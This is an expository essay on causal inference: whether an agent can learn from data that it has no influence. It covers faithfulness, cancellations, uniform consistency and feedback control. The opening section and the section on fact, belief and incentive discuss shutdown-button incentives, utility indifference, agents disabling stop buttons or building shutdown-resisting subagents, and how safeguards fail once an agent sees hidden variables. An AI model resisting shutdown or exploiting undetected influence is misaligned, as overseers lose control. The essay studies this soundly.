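# Can an agent reliably learn that it has no influence over something?

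## What it means to have no influence, and to learn it

An agent (a person, an animal, or a computer program that chooses actions) has influence over some part of the world if its actions make a difference there. It has no influence over most of the world. A farmer, for example, cannot change the weather, and a lottery player cannot change the draw. Whether an agent can reliably learn that it lacks influence, from what it observes and tries, is a question for causal inference, the part of statistics and philosophy that distinguishes causes from correlations.

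AI safety researchers have a practical reason to ask this question. Several proposals for keeping an advanced AI system under human control work only if the system concludes, or acts as though it had concluded, that it cannot affect something. That may be the button that shuts it down, the person who reads its answers, or the world outside the sealed computer on which it runs. A system that expects less reward after being shut down has a reason to keep people away from the button. One remedy is utility indifference, which *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) credits to Armstrong. On shutdown, the system receives whatever reward it would have expected had it kept running, so it should neither seek the button nor avoid it. The system has as much power over the button as before, but no longer has a reason to use it. Other proposals change the system's power or its beliefs about that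 power, and we need some vocabulary to distinguish them.

### Interventions, graphs and confounders

Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it, while everything else works as before. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), the flame in a gas grill normally depends on the gas and the igniter, but someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match has intervened on the flame. An action A has a causal effect on an outcome Y, or influence over it, if setting A to one value by intervention leads to a different Y than setting it to another.

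A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. An arrow means that changing the cause changes the effect under at least one setting of the other variables. A missing arrow means that the change makes no direct difference under any setting, which is a stronger claim. On the grill, for example, the gas makes no difference to the flame while the igniter is off. Someone who turned the knob a hundred times in that state would correctly record no effect each time, but would be wrong to conclude that the knob has no influence over the flame.

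A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it can create a correlation between them or hide one. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give the case of a job-training programme: motivated people enrol more often and also find work more easily, so enrolment and employment would go together even if the programme taught nothing. The smallest graph with a confounder has three variables:

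```
      Z
    ↙   ↘
   A  →  Y
```

Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, use a graph of this shape in which A is the number of cigarettes a person smokes in a year, Y is a measure of later disease, and Z stands for everything that might cause both. The researcher sees A and Y but not Z.

Two assumptions connect such a graph to data. Under the first, the Markov condition, a variable is statistically independent of everything except its own direct and indirect effects once its direct causes have fixed values. So if A does not affect Y, Y does not affect A, and the two share no common cause, they are independent. Randomised experiments depend on this. When a coin flip decides who smokes, the arrow from Z to A disappears, and any remaining dependence between A and Y must come from A's influence on Y.

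That reasoning goes from a correlation to an influence. To learn that it has no influence, an agent must infer the lack of an arrow from the lack of a correlation, which the Markov condition does not allow. The agent must assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the graph requires it, never because effects happen to cancel.

Robins and colleagues give a numerical example of cancellation. Smoking, A, equals aZ plus noise, and disease, Y, equals bA + cZ plus noise, with all three variables scaled to a variance of one. The covariance of A and Y is then b + ac, which is exactly zero when a = 0.9, c = −0.8 and b = 0.72. Smoking has a large effect on disease in this model, but an observer who cannot see Z finds no correlation between them.

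The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellations have probability zero, because the values for which b = −ac form a surface inside a three-dimensional space, and a point chosen at random from the space has no chance of landing on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly treats faithfulness as a methodological rule for preferring a graph that implies the independence over one that merely permits it, and not as a truth about causes. That seems right, but the defence works only if nothing tunes the values towards cancellation. Near-cancellations also have a positive probability, and they can mislead any test on a limited sample.

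### No effect on the average, the distribution, or any single case

Even if the agent can experiment as much as it likes and confounding is no longer a worry, "no influence" can mean several things. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives an example in which each of the twenty members of Zeus's extended family may or may not receive a heart transplant. Ten would die if they all had the transplant, and ten would die if none of them did. The average effect is zero, and since the outcome has only two values, the distribution of outcomes is also the same. Yet the transplant determines whether twelve of the twenty die, killing six and saving the other six.

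When there are more than two possible outcomes, an action can also change their distribution without changing the average. For example, one setting of a heater might hold a room at 20 degrees while another leaves it at 10 or 30 with equal odds. An agent whose score depends on the mean temperature can rightly treat the choice as irrelevant, even though it matters to the people in the room. An agent that finds no effect on the average has therefore learned little about effects on the variance or the extremes. Wang and colleagues describe separate measures for effects on the quantiles of an outcome.

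The distinction between the average and the single case goes back to the founders of experimental statistics. Ding (2014), in *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference*, contrasts the hypothesis of Jerzy Neyman, that the average effect is zero, with that of Ronald Fisher, that the effect is zero for every unit:

- Neyman: the average of Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0) over all units i is 0.
- Fisher: Yᵢ(1) = Yᵢ(0) for every unit i.

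Here Yᵢ(1) is the outcome unit i would have with the treatment, and Yᵢ(0) is the outcome it would have without it. Fisher's hypothesis implies Neyman's, since an average of zeros is zero, but Neyman's does not imply Fisher's, as the example of Zeus's family shows.

Fisher's hypothesis can be harder to refute than Neyman's, even though it is more demanding. Ding simulated 1,000 random assignments of 100 units, half of them treated, in a setting where both hypotheses were false. In 15 runs, the standard tests rejected Neyman's hypothesis but not Fisher's. With 70 units treated, 30 untreated and a wider spread among the treated outcomes, this happened in 62 runs. The tests never rejected Fisher's hypothesis without also rejecting Neyman's. Fisher's test tends to use a larger estimate of the chance variation, so it misses effects that Neyman's test detects. An agent that tested "my action changes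 nothing in any case" and failed to refute it would therefore have learned very little.

A deeper obstacle is what statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. Each unit either receives the treatment or does not, so nobody sees its outcome both with and without the treatment. Experiments can estimate an average effect, or an effect on the distribution of outcomes, as precisely as the sample allows, but they generally do not determine the effect on a single case.

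### The parity example

In the smallest case where this matters, the agent takes one action A, which is 0 or 1, and cannot see a fair coin U, which is also 0 or 1. Let Y be 1 if A and U differ, and 0 otherwise.

| Hidden coin U | Y if A = 0 | Y if A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the agent sets A to 0, Y is 1 when the coin shows 1, which is half the time. If it sets A to 1, Y is 1 when the coin shows 0, which is also half the time. So the action doesn't affect the average or distribution of Y. But in each row of the table, changing the action would have changed the outcome. The example also violates faithfulness, because A and Y are independent even though there is an arrow from A to Y.

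In another world, Y equals U and the action does nothing. Emadi (2026) proves in *The Causal Description Gap* that no experiment that sets the variables to fixed values can distinguish the two worlds, no matter how often it is repeated. In a larger system with m separate pairs of action and outcome, each wired in one of the two ways, all 2ᵐ possible worlds give the same experimental results.

The idea is older than this proof. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a version from Judea Pearl in which a player bets on a fair coin, and observes that the player can do no better than guess in both worlds. Wang and colleagues give a version with a $10,000 prize for calling a coin flip correctly. Suppose you call heads and lose. Calling heads instead of tails had no effect on your chance of winning, but given how the coin fell, it cost you $10,000.

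The difference between the two worlds doesn't matter to an agent that never sees the coin. But if the agent sees U before it acts, it can make Y equal to 1 every time by choosing A to differ from U, or 0 every time by matching U. Its influence has gone from undetectable to complete, and only what it can observe has changed. Whether a coin counts as hidden also depends on the observer, since the output of a random-number generator is unpredictable only to someone who cannot work out its starting value.

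This can happen even if the coin is not fair. If U is 1 with probability p, moving A from 0 to 1 changes the chance that Y is 1 by 1 − 2p. At p = 0.51, that chance drops by two percentage points, which many experimenters would dismiss as negligible. An agent that sees the coin still has total control over Y, so a small average effect does not limit what a better-informed agent could do.

Data on what happens when people choose for themselves can sometimes reveal that a drug with no average effect still affects individuals. *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2021) describes a drug trial in which 10% of patients die with the drug and 10% die without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save a tenth of the patients and kill another tenth. Suppose a survey then finds that all patients who were free to choose survived, whether or not they took the drug. Some of them evidently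 knew which choice was better for them, and that knowledge could help only if the choice affected their survival. Any difference between the survival rates in the survey and the trial shows that the drug affects some patients, provided that the two groups come from the same population and respond to the drug in the same way.

In a fuller example, a trial finds the same benefit for both sexes, with about 49% surviving with the drug and 21% without it. Combining the trial with survival data on patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug shows that it saves 28% of women and harms none, but saves 49% of men and kills 21%.

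An agent can apply this comparison to itself by measuring its results both when it acts at random and when it follows its own judgement. A difference proves that its actions matter in individual cases, but finding no difference doesn't prove that they don't, because an agent that cannot observe U scores one half either way.

### Fact, belief and incentive

Up to this point the question has been whether an agent has influence. Whether it believes that it has, and whether it would gain from using it, are separate matters, and any one of the three can be missing while the other two are present:

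- A gambler blows on the dice. He has no influence over them, but he believes he has some, and he would profit from it.
- A pedestrian takes a working crossing button for a dummy. She believes she has no influence over the lights, but she has, and she would get across sooner by using it.
- A model agent in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) makes cars and can press or disable its own stop button. It has the influence and its calculations take account of it, but if neither act changes the number of cars produced, it has no incentive to do either.

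*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines the last of these ideas precisely. A variable has "value of control" if the agent would score higher by setting it, whether or not the agent can do so. It carries an "instrumental control incentive" if the agent can also influence it. The test for this incentive is whether the expected score would change if the decision changed that variable while the decision's other effects stayed the same. The incentive is possible only if the causal graph has a path of arrows from the decision through the variable to the score.

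Their example is a system that recommends posts and is scored on clicks. The posts shift the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks, so the system has an incentive to influence those opinions. They propose scoring the system on predicted clicks instead, using a separately trained model of what the original user would have liked. The posts may shift opinions as much as before, but this doesn't raise the system's score. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) generalises the approach by scoring an action only on effects that travel along permitted paths.

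Removing an agent's incentive to influence something does not necessarily remove its influence. Everitt and colleagues note that their concept leaves out side effects: every optimal policy (best rule for choosing actions) might change a variable in a particular way without any incentive to do so. Exact indifference is also easy to upset. The car-making agent prefers to press or disable the button as soon as doing so yields more cars, and *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* points out that a system might gain slightly by reusing the button's parts for something else. Even when indifference holds, utility-indifferent agents do not prepare for a shutdown instruction, according to *Human Control* (2023), and may therefore build subagents that resist one.

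The gambler and the pedestrian make opposite errors. The gambler believes he has control that he lacks. This error can do harm, since a system convinced that it could block its shutdown might break things trying. But the gambler's belief doesn't change how the dice fall, and if he learns the truth, he stops blowing on them.

The pedestrian's error, failing to notice control that one has, is the worse one for a safety design. While the error lasts, the agent keeps having effects that it does not take into account, and the error may not last. Suppose that designers trust the agent in the parity example to leave Y alone because it has concluded, from thousands of fair trials, that it cannot affect Y. If a higher Y would raise its score, the agent already has an incentive to influence Y and lacks only the knowledge that it can. Once it sees U, the safeguard is gone, even though nobody has changed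 its goals or permissions. A more capable agent is likely to reach that point sooner. A design that teaches an agent it has no influence when it has some deliberately creates this situation.

Ordinary statistical practice is little help here because it guards mainly against the gambler's error of seeing influence where there is none. A standard significance test assumes no effect and rejects that assumption only on strong evidence. An equivalence test instead assumes a large effect, so it requires strong evidence for the claim that a safety design depends on, which is that the effect is at most small.

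## Inferring no effect from observation alone

An observer who cannot experiment can rely only on correlations, so the best possible evidence of no influence is the absence of a correlation. In the smoking model of Robins and colleagues, that evidence can mislead even when the sample is enormous and every measurement is accurate.

### A large effect behind a tiny correlation

In that model, smoking is A = aZ + noise and disease is Y = bA + cZ + noise, where Z is the unseen common cause, the noise terms are independent and every variable has a variance of one. Putting the second equation into the covariance gives

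cov(A, Y) = b·var(A) + c·cov(A, Z) = b + ac.

The term b is the effect of smoking on disease, and ac is the common cause's contribution. In the case where they cancel (b = 0.72, a = 0.9, c = −0.8), people with a high Z smoke more but are healthier for other reasons. Making people smoke one standard deviation more would still raise the disease measure by 0.72 standard deviations.

If c is −0.79 instead, the correlation becomes 0.72 − 0.711 = 0.009, so the model no longer violates faithfulness, the assumption that independence never comes from cancelling effects. But a standard two-sided test at the 5% level needs about 130,000 observations to have a 90% chance of distinguishing this correlation from zero. With 10,000 observations, it would miss the correlation about 85% of the time. At c = −0.799, the correlation is 0.0009, and the test needs about 13 million observations for the same 90%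 chance.

Detecting the correlation doesn't establish an effect either. Robins and colleagues study procedures that infer a causal graph from data. If Z comes first, then A, then Y, there are eight possible graphs. Under faithfulness, A and Y are independent in three of them, none of which has an arrow from A to Y, so a procedure that finds no correlation returns "no effect". A and Y are correlated in the other five. Four of these contain the arrow, but in the fifth the common cause Z produces the whole correlation, so a procedure that finds a correlation can only return "no conclusion".

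The observer in this example therefore never learns that smoking causes disease. At best, 130,000 observations replace a false "no effect" with "no conclusion".

### Why no sample size is enough

Robins and colleagues treat a test as a rule that takes n observations and returns "no effect", "an effect" or "no decision". They compare two standards for such a rule:

- A test is pointwise consistent if, for each possible distribution taken separately, the chance of a wrong answer goes to zero as n grows.
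- A test is uniformly consistent if the worst chance of a wrong answer, over all possible distributions at once, goes to zero as n grows.

If θ is the effect of A on Y, the two standards require the following of a wrong "no effect":

```
pointwise:  for each distribution with θ ≠ 0,
            Pr("no effect") → 0

uniform:    for each δ > 0,
            the largest Pr("no effect") over all
            distributions with |θ| ≥ δ  → 0
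```

Only the uniform standard lets an observer choose a sample size in advance. Suppose the observer will accept a 1% chance of missing any effect of 0.1 or more. With a uniformly consistent test, one sample size achieves this for every possible distribution. If the test is only pointwise consistent, the sample size needed depends on the distribution, so the observer would have to know the distribution to choose it.

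A test that always returned "no decision" would meet both standards, so Robins and colleagues consider only tests that settle on a definite answer for at least one distribution. Their main theorem covers the case where A and Y each take two values and Z takes finitely many. If the observer can see Z, a test can meet both standards. If the observer cannot see Z but assumes faithfulness, some tests are pointwise consistent but none are uniformly consistent. If the observer neither sees Z nor assumes faithfulness, no test is even pointwise consistent.

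The pointwise consistent test compares the rate of disease among smokers and non-smokers. It returns "no effect" if the difference is smaller than √(log n / n), where n is the number of people, and "no decision" otherwise. The threshold falls from about 0.030 for 10,000 people to 0.004 for a million, so any fixed nonzero difference eventually exceeds it. However, the difference can be arbitrarily small even when the effect is large.

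The proof depends on constructing such cases. For example, suppose that half the population smokes and that only susceptible people ever fall ill. Suppose also that 95% of non-smokers and 55% of smokers are susceptible.

| | Susceptible | Ill, if susceptible | Ill overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 95% | 10 in 19 | 50% |
| Smokers | 55% | 10 in 11 | 50% |

Someone who cannot see who is susceptible finds the same rate of illness among smokers and nonsmokers. But three quarters of the whole population is susceptible, so 68% would fall ill if everyone smoked and 39% if nobody did.

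This example violates faithfulness because the rates of illness match exactly. If 55.1% of smokers are susceptible instead of 55%, the example satisfies faithfulness, but the two rates differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and telling them apart would take roughly 13 million people. If the observer has that many, a smaller change to the 55% makes the rates too close to tell apart again. So for every sample size, there is a faithful distribution with a large effect that looks like independence. A test that returns "no effect" for independent data will almost always return it for that distribution too, which means a larger sample doesn't lower the test's worst-case chance of error.

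The procedure never returns "an effect" because a different construction can reproduce any observed pattern without any effect of smoking on illness. In this construction, the hidden Z has four values, one for each combination of smoking and illness, and determines both.

The result holds for any kind of test, including Bayesian and model-scoring methods. No valid confidence interval for the effect narrows to the true value as data accumulate, so the observer cannot even conclude that the effect is small. Measuring more variables doesn't help while some common cause might remain hidden, as Robins and colleagues prove for linear models with normal noise. Even an observer who has measured every common cause needs further assumptions if those causes are continuous or take very many values.

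Randomising A restores uniform consistency, because the difference in disease rates between the groups then equals the effect, and uniformly consistent tests for such a difference exist. In the linear model with c = −0.79, assigning cigarettes at random with the same spread as before would give a correlation of about 0.5, and the test that needed 130,000 observations would need fewer than 40. No amount of extra data therefore makes up for an observer's inability to intervene.

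### How much depends on the prior

A uniform guarantee must hold even in the worst case, and a Bayesian might reasonably object that the worst cases are too rare to matter. As n grows, the distributions on which a test can still fail lie closer to exact cancellation. If the observer starts with a fixed, smooth prior over the strengths of the arrows and gives each of the eight graphs some probability, the prior probability of these distributions shrinks to zero. When A and Y are independent, the posterior odds of an effect also go to zero, and the Bayesian correctly concludes that there is none.

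But this requires a large enough prior probability that there is no hidden confounding. Robins and colleagues report that if this probability is small enough relative to the sample size, the odds never become decisive, however independent A and Y look.

As a rough calculation, n observations confine the correlation to a band about 1/√n wide, which is 0.01 for 10,000 observations. Under a smooth prior, the probability of cancellation close enough to fall inside that band is about the same size, perhaps one in a hundred. An observer will therefore prefer the absence of confounding to cancellation as the explanation if they gave it a prior probability of one half, but not if they gave it one in a thousand.

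How likely it is, before seeing the data, that two variables have no common causes depends on the subject. In studies of diet or smoking, few people would think it likely, because wealth, education and general health affect almost everything. It is also unlikely when an agent studies records of its own past behaviour, if it chose those actions in response to conditions that also affected the outcome. In both cases, there is good reason to doubt that a lack of correlation means there is no effect.

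### How common near-cancellations are

In *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, Zhang and Spirtes raise two objections to the usual defence of faithfulness, which is that exact cancellations have probability zero. The defence is of little use to anyone who cares about the worst case. It also relies on a smooth prior, which is unreasonable for systems where a mechanism such as a thermostat keeps the effects in balance.

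Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, studied what share of possible models is almost unfaithful. They considered linear models with normal noise in which the strength of every arrow is distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. A model counts as almost unfaithful if some pair of variables that the graph allows to be dependent has a correlation between −λ and λ, possibly after controlling for other variables.

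A graph with three variables and all three arrows has six such correlations, and each is zero on a surface inside the cube of possible strengths. The surfaces have no volume, but the region within λ of them does. Adding variables or arrows adds surfaces and makes them curve more, so the region near them fills more of the space. Uhler and colleagues found that the almost unfaithful share "can be surprisingly large" even with ten variables, an average of two neighbours each, and λ = 0.01. The standard procedures need λ to be about 1/√n for n observations, so λ = 0.01 corresponds to roughly 10,000 observations.

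In the three-variable case, which we can work out directly, about 6% of the possible strengths put at least one of the six correlations below 0.01. Nearly half of this 6% comes from weak arrows, which are harmless if the observer only wants to know whether an effect is large. The rest comes from near-cancellation.

This becomes the smoking problem if the first variable is the hidden common cause, the second is the action and the third is the outcome. The correlation between action and outcome is then below 0.01 in about 1% of models. In more than a third of those models, the strength of the action's effect exceeds 0.2, where the maximum is 1. So if strengths were spread evenly, a tiny correlation would be rare and would be weak evidence of a tiny effect.

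These figures refute the idea that cancellation is too improbable to worry about, but they don't show how often a particular field will be misled. Real systems are not random draws from a cube, and many of them lack most of the possible causal arrows, which makes a missing correlation better evidence of no effect.

### Stronger assumptions and what they cost

One response is to assume that near-cancellation does not occur. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes 2012, first presented in 2003) proposes two such assumptions. One of them, λ-strong-faithfulness, requires every dependence that the graph allows to have a correlation larger than some fixed λ, after holding any other variables fixed. The standard discovery procedures are then uniformly consistent without modification.

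This stronger assumption is much less plausible. It rules out weak arrows as well as near-cancellations, and Uhler and colleagues studied the volumes of models that violate it. Making it also means assuming much of what the observer wanted to find out. An observer who assumes that every influence leaves a correlation above 0.05 can test for no influence, but that assumption rules out the smoking model, where the correlation is 0.009.

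The second proposal, the k-Constraint, requires each correlation between two variables to be at least k times the direct effect between them. It allows weak direct effects but rules out a large effect behind a small correlation. Zhang and Spirtes suggest that social scientists already assume something like this when they drop variables with insignificant coefficients from a regression and interpret the remaining coefficients as causes. In the smoking model, the correlation is 0.009 and the effect is 0.72, so k could be at most 1/80. An observer who assumed a k of 0.1 would conclude that the effect was no larger than 0.09, an eighth of its real size. The procedures also need modifying under this assumption, and return "no conclusion" more often.

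Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, weaken the requirement further. They impose it only within triangles, meaning sets of three variables with an arrow between each pair. For the pair X and Z in a triangle with Y, the condition is

|correlation of X and Z, given W| ≥ k × |direct effect between X and Z|.

If X and Z both point to Y, then X and Z must be dependent given every set W of other variables that includes Y. If they don't both point to Y, they must be dependent given every W that leaves Y out.

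Their first theorem shows that a cautious discovery procedure is uniformly consistent in the arrows it draws. But a missing arrow does not count as an error, so the theorem does not support a conclusion of no effect. To support one, they need a second procedure, which checks whether the arrows it found account for all the dependence in the data. If the check succeeds, the procedure estimates the effect between unconnected variables as zero, and the worst-case chance that any of its estimates is off by more than a chosen amount goes to zero. If the check fails, it returns "Unknown" for every pair.

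This guarantee has several drawbacks. The procedure must hold larger sets of variables fixed, so it takes more computation and relies on less powerful tests. Spirtes and Zhang say it is unclear whether their assumption is substantially more likely to be true than strong faithfulness. They also assume there are no hidden common causes, which is the most serious drawback for an agent that wants to know about its own influence.

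An agent usually knows that its action came before the outcome. If it has also measured every common cause, and these take only a few values, Robins and colleagues have shown that it can test for an effect without assuming faithfulness. The k-triangle assumption helps a scientist who doesn't know which variable came first, but not an agent that knows the order and cannot observe the common cause Z. Strong faithfulness can be extended to hidden common causes, but only by assuming that they never nearly cancel an effect.

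### When the data reveal a cancellation

The observer can sometimes test for unfaithfulness instead of assuming it is absent. Zhang and Spirtes give the example of a bell and two fair coins. The bell rings with probability 0.2 if the coins match and 0.8 if they differ. Each coin on its own is independent of the bell, which rings half the time whether that coin shows heads or tails. This is a noisy version of the parity example, with the second coin in the role of U.

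An observer who records both coins and the bell can detect a violation of faithfulness. Each pair of variables is independent, yet the first coin and the bell are dependent once the second coin is fixed. No faithful causal graph of the three variables produces this pattern. If the observer records only one coin and the bell, the two are independent, and the data contain no sign of an effect.

Their second example is a contraceptive pill that affects blood clots in two ways. It promotes them through a chemical in the blood, and it prevents them by preventing pregnancy, which also causes clots. Suppose that these two effects cancel exactly, and that researchers measure only the pill, pregnancy and clots. The independences in the data then perfectly match a graph in which the pill and clots are separate causes of pregnancy, and the pill has no effect on clots. This graph is wrong, but no test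 of those independences can expose the error.

The pill counts as a direct cause of clots here only because the blood chemical is missing from the data. Its overall effect on clots is zero, so an observer would be right to infer that it has no overall effect, but wrong to infer that it does not act on the blood at all. If the researchers also measured a step between pregnancy and clotting, such as the speed of blood flow, the triangle would disappear and the violation would become detectable. Zhang and Spirtes prove that, given the Markov condition and a graph with no unnecessary arrows, every undetectable violation of this kind involves a triangle.

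They recommend Conservative PC, a modified version of the PC algorithm. PC is a standard discovery procedure that starts with a link between every two variables, deletes each link for which it finds an independence, and then works out the directions of the remaining links. Conservative PC checks more independences before choosing a direction and marks the direction as ambiguous if they conflict. In simulations, this added little computing time and made the results more accurate on samples of moderate size, even where faithfulness held. However, this caution applies only to directions. Conservative PC still deletes a link when it finds an independence, and so concludes that neither variable directly affects the other.

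Detection does not help in the smoking model. The observer sees only two variables, and their independence perfectly fits the graph with no arrow between them. Recording Z would solve the problem, but the observer could then measure the effect directly.

### Recent methods

Current methods still infer the absence of an effect from the absence of a correlation. *Local Covariate Selection for Average Causal Effect Estimation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows for hidden common causes and includes a rule for concluding that X has no effect on Y. The rule applies if X and Y are independent once a suitable set of other variables is held fixed, or if a third variable is correlated with X but not with Y. For example, if cigarette prices are correlated with smoking but not with disease, smoking presumably does not cause disease. The soundness proof assumes that the independence judgements are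 correct and that no independence results from influences cancelling out. With finite data, the theorem of Robins and colleagues still applies.

*Since Faithfulness Fails* (Olko, Gajewski et al., 2025) examined whether neural networks do better at causal discovery. It first estimated how common near-violations of faithfulness are in random graphs with non-linear effects. With six variables and an average of one neighbour each, only about half of the distributions were strongly faithful at λ = 0.03, and about 20% at λ = 0.1.

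They then tested the networks under favorable conditions. They generated 90 datasets from graphs of five variables, using small neural networks to produce the effects, and fitted networks of the same design to the data. They trained a separate network for every possible set of direct causes of each variable and scored every possible graph, so a poor search could not explain a failure. The table shows how many times the method recovered the correct graph, ignoring differences in arrow direction that observation cannot settle.

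| Observations | Graphs recovered, out of 90 |
|---|---|
| 80 | 6 |
| 250 | 26 |
| 2,500 | 34 |
| 8,000 | 35 |

Increasing the data from 2,500 to 8,000 observations let the method recover just one more graph. Even with 8,000, the average estimated graph had almost two errors, where the true graphs had about 8.4 links. The datasets that the method solved with only 20 observations had an estimated λ of around 0.2, while those that took 8,000 all had an estimated λ below 0.05.

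Olko and colleagues also compared four published neural methods on graphs of up to 30 variables. More data did not consistently improve their accuracy. Across 90 distributions with ten variables, the rank correlation between the estimated λ and the number of errors was −0.46, so the methods did worse where the data were closer to unfaithful. The correlation is only moderate, so other causes may also have contributed to the errors. The estimate of λ also uses a rank correlation, which can be near zero for a strong relationship that rises and then falls, so the estimate may exaggerate how many distributions are almost unfaithful. The experiment with five variables is stronger evidence because it removed most of the other explanations.

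None of these results separates missed effects from invented ones. Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control*, do make that distinction, and they control the invented ones. Their version of Conservative PC limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of the reported links that are false. They count a wrong direction as false if it implies a dependence that isn't there. The bound is

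false discovery rate ≤ (Δ + 1)α + p,

where Δ is the largest number of neighbours any variable has, α is the significance level, and p is the chance that a preliminary step overlooks a dependence. With Δ = 3, α = 0.01 and p = 0.01, at most 5% of the reported links should be false on average.

The bound holds under a very weak form of faithfulness that depends on a number m chosen by the user. Jahn and colleagues drew 1,000 random linear models with ten variables and tested how often each assumption appeared to fail. The usual assumptions appeared to fail very often, but the weaker one rarely did at m = 2. On three models they built with exact cancellations, their method made almost no false discoveries, while PC, Conservative PC and a score-based method all made errors. The method assumes linear effects, normal noise and no hidden common causes. It often leaves the directions of many arrows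 ambiguous, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of ambiguities.

Its guarantee helps a scientist avoid announcing a cause that isn't real, but it doesn't help someone who wants to rely on the absence of an effect, because Jahn and colleagues place no limit on how many real effects the method misses. A procedure that deleted every link would have a false discovery rate of zero, even though it would miss every real effect. To protect against missed effects, a method would have to keep each link until the data show that any dependence is negligible. Even then, an observer who cannot see Z would have shown only that the correlation is negligible, and the effect could still be large. In the smoking model, the correlation is 0.009 and the effect is 0.72.

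## The thermostat, where real influence leaves no correlation

In the smoking model, the correlation between smoking and disease disappears only at special values such as c = −0.8. A thermostat removes the correlation between temperature and other influences at almost any setting, because it is designed to stop the temperature from responding to them.

### A simulated controller

Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, argues that faithfulness fails for control systems in general. These are devices that use energy to hold some quantity near a set value, whatever else pushes on it. Examples are a room thermostat, a car's cruise control and the regulation of body temperature in mammals. Kennaway's first example has two equations:

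```
dO/dt = k(R − P)      the controller
P = O + D             its surroundings
```

P is the quantity under control, here the temperature of a room, and R is its set value. O is the controller's output, here the heating. D is the disturbance, which is everything else that affects P, such as the weather and open windows. The controller raises its output when P is below R and lowers it when P is above R, without measuring D. The gain, k, determines how quickly it reacts.

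Kennaway held R at 0 and set k to 100, so the controller compensated for a disturbance in about a hundredth of a second. D varied smoothly and randomly, with a standard deviation of one, and its value at any moment was unrelated to its value a second earlier. The simulation ran for 1,000 seconds.

| Pair | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| O and P | yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
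| P and D | yes, from D to P | 0.043 |
| O and D | none, only through P | −0.999 |

The two directly linked pairs are almost uncorrelated, while the pair with no direct link is almost perfectly correlated. Someone who inferred causes from these figures would connect the weather to the heating and conclude that neither has anything to do with the temperature. The two small correlations also don't stand out from chance, since Kennaway found that unrelated signals of this kind, recorded for the same length of time, have correlations with a standard deviation of 0.023.

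### Why the pattern is no accident

When R is 0, the first equation gives P as −1/k times the rate of change of O. Over a long period, a quantity that stays within bounds is uncorrelated with its rate of change, because it passes each level about as often on the way up as on the way down. Kennaway proves this from the fact that the integral of O × dO/dt depends only on the values of O at the start and the end. The correlation of O and P is therefore zero for every positive gain and every disturbance that keeps O within bounds.

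The rest of the table follows from the zero covariance between O and P. Since D = P − O, the covariance of P and D equals the variance of P, so their correlation is the standard deviation of P divided by that of D. In the simulation, D's standard deviation was 23.2 times P's, which gives a correlation of 1/23.2, or 0.043. The same algebra gives −√(1 − 0.043²), or −0.999, for O and D.

Doubling the gain would leave the correlation between O and P at zero and roughly halve the one between P and D. The usual defence of faithfulness, that exact cancellations have probability zero, doesn't apply here, because every positive gain makes O and P uncorrelated and every high gain makes P and D nearly so. Collecting more data wouldn't strengthen the correlations either, though a recording about three times as long would usually be enough to show that the 0.043 between P and D is not due to chance.

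Even a better statistic than correlation can miss a causal link. Kennaway shows this with a capacitor, where the current is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage. There is only one causal path, so nothing cancels, yet the correlation is zero. If the voltage varies randomly and someone takes readings in quick succession, the points trace visible curves that reveal the connection. If the readings are further apart than the time over which the voltage stays related to its past values, the points form a shapeless cloud. Voltage and current are then close to independent by any measure, so no statistic could recover the link.

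Recording the disturbances would help, since P is exactly O + D, but in practice nobody can record all of them. Kennaway split D into a measured part and an unmeasured part, which had a tenth of the total variance. The sum of O and the measured part correlated with P at only 0.132, because the unmeasured part varied about seven times as much as P did. A better controller would make P vary even less.

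The triangle condition of Zhang and Spirtes, which is meant to make violations of faithfulness detectable, doesn't solve the problem. Their work excludes feedback loops, but Kennaway applied the condition to a version of the controller in which R also varies. For the condition to hold, twelve correlations had to be nonzero, and six of them were zero. According to Kennaway, the data from each example system are faithful to some causal graph, but never to the true one, so an observer has no sign that anything is wrong.

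### Opening a window

Randomisation solved the smoking problem because it removed the influence of the hidden common cause. In a heated room there may be no common cause to remove. Suppose someone flips a coin each day to decide whether to open a window, and reads the thermometer an hour later. The heater works harder on days when the window is open, so the temperature is almost the same as on other days.

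In Kennaway's model, a lasting disturbance of size d changes P by d at first, and t seconds later P differs from its set value by

d × e^(−kt).

If the heating takes ten minutes to react instead of a hundredth of a second, an open window that would cool the room by 5 degrees if the heating didn't respond still makes a difference of 1.8 degrees after ten minutes. After an hour, the difference is about a hundredth of a degree. By then, a test for negligible effects would find the window's effect negligible at any sensible margin.

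Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, study this behaviour, known as perfect adaptation, in which a variable responds briefly to a lasting change and then returns to its old value. They give conditions under which experimental data reveal perfect adaptation even if the experimenter measures only after the system has settled. They also show that perfect adaptation can lead causal discovery algorithms to draw arrows in the wrong direction, and they apply their method to a protein signalling pathway.

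The coin-flip experiment correctly shows that opening the window makes no lasting difference to the temperature while the thermostat works, whereas in the smoking case "no effect" was false. It would be a mistake to expect the same result in a room without heating, because the experiment measures the window's effect together with the heater's response to it, and without heating only the window's effect remains.

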